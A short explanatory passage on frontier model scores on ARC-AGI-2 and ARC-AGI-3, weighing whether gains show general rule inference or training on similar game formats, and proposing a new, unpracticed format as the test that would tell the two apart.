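The first four models do well on the older puzzles and very badly on the interactive games. If they had learned general principles for inferring rules, we might expect them to do better on the games. But the games also require exploration and a long memory, and the harness may lower some models' scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, and at least part of that gap came from discarded reasoning.

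GPT-6's results could mean that it learned to explore and model unfamiliar environments in general, or that its training included many games in the style of ARC-AGI-3, whose format had been public since a preview in July 2025. Keeping the test games secret prevents a model from memorizing them, but developers can still generate similar ones. The foundation anticipated this problem, which it called "domain-specific overfitting", and outsiders would need access to the training data to rule it out.

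The readings are also partly compatible, because widening the default domain can teach a more general policy, as it did for the CoinRun agents. But they imply different results in a format that no developer has had a chance to practice. First scores should be high if broad training has taught models general principles. If it has mainly widened the default domain, scores should start low and rise once developers can train on similar tasks. The models tested at the full release in March 2026 scored below 1%, although their developers could already have seen the preview. Astra and its successors have not yet been tested on a format that is new to their developers.
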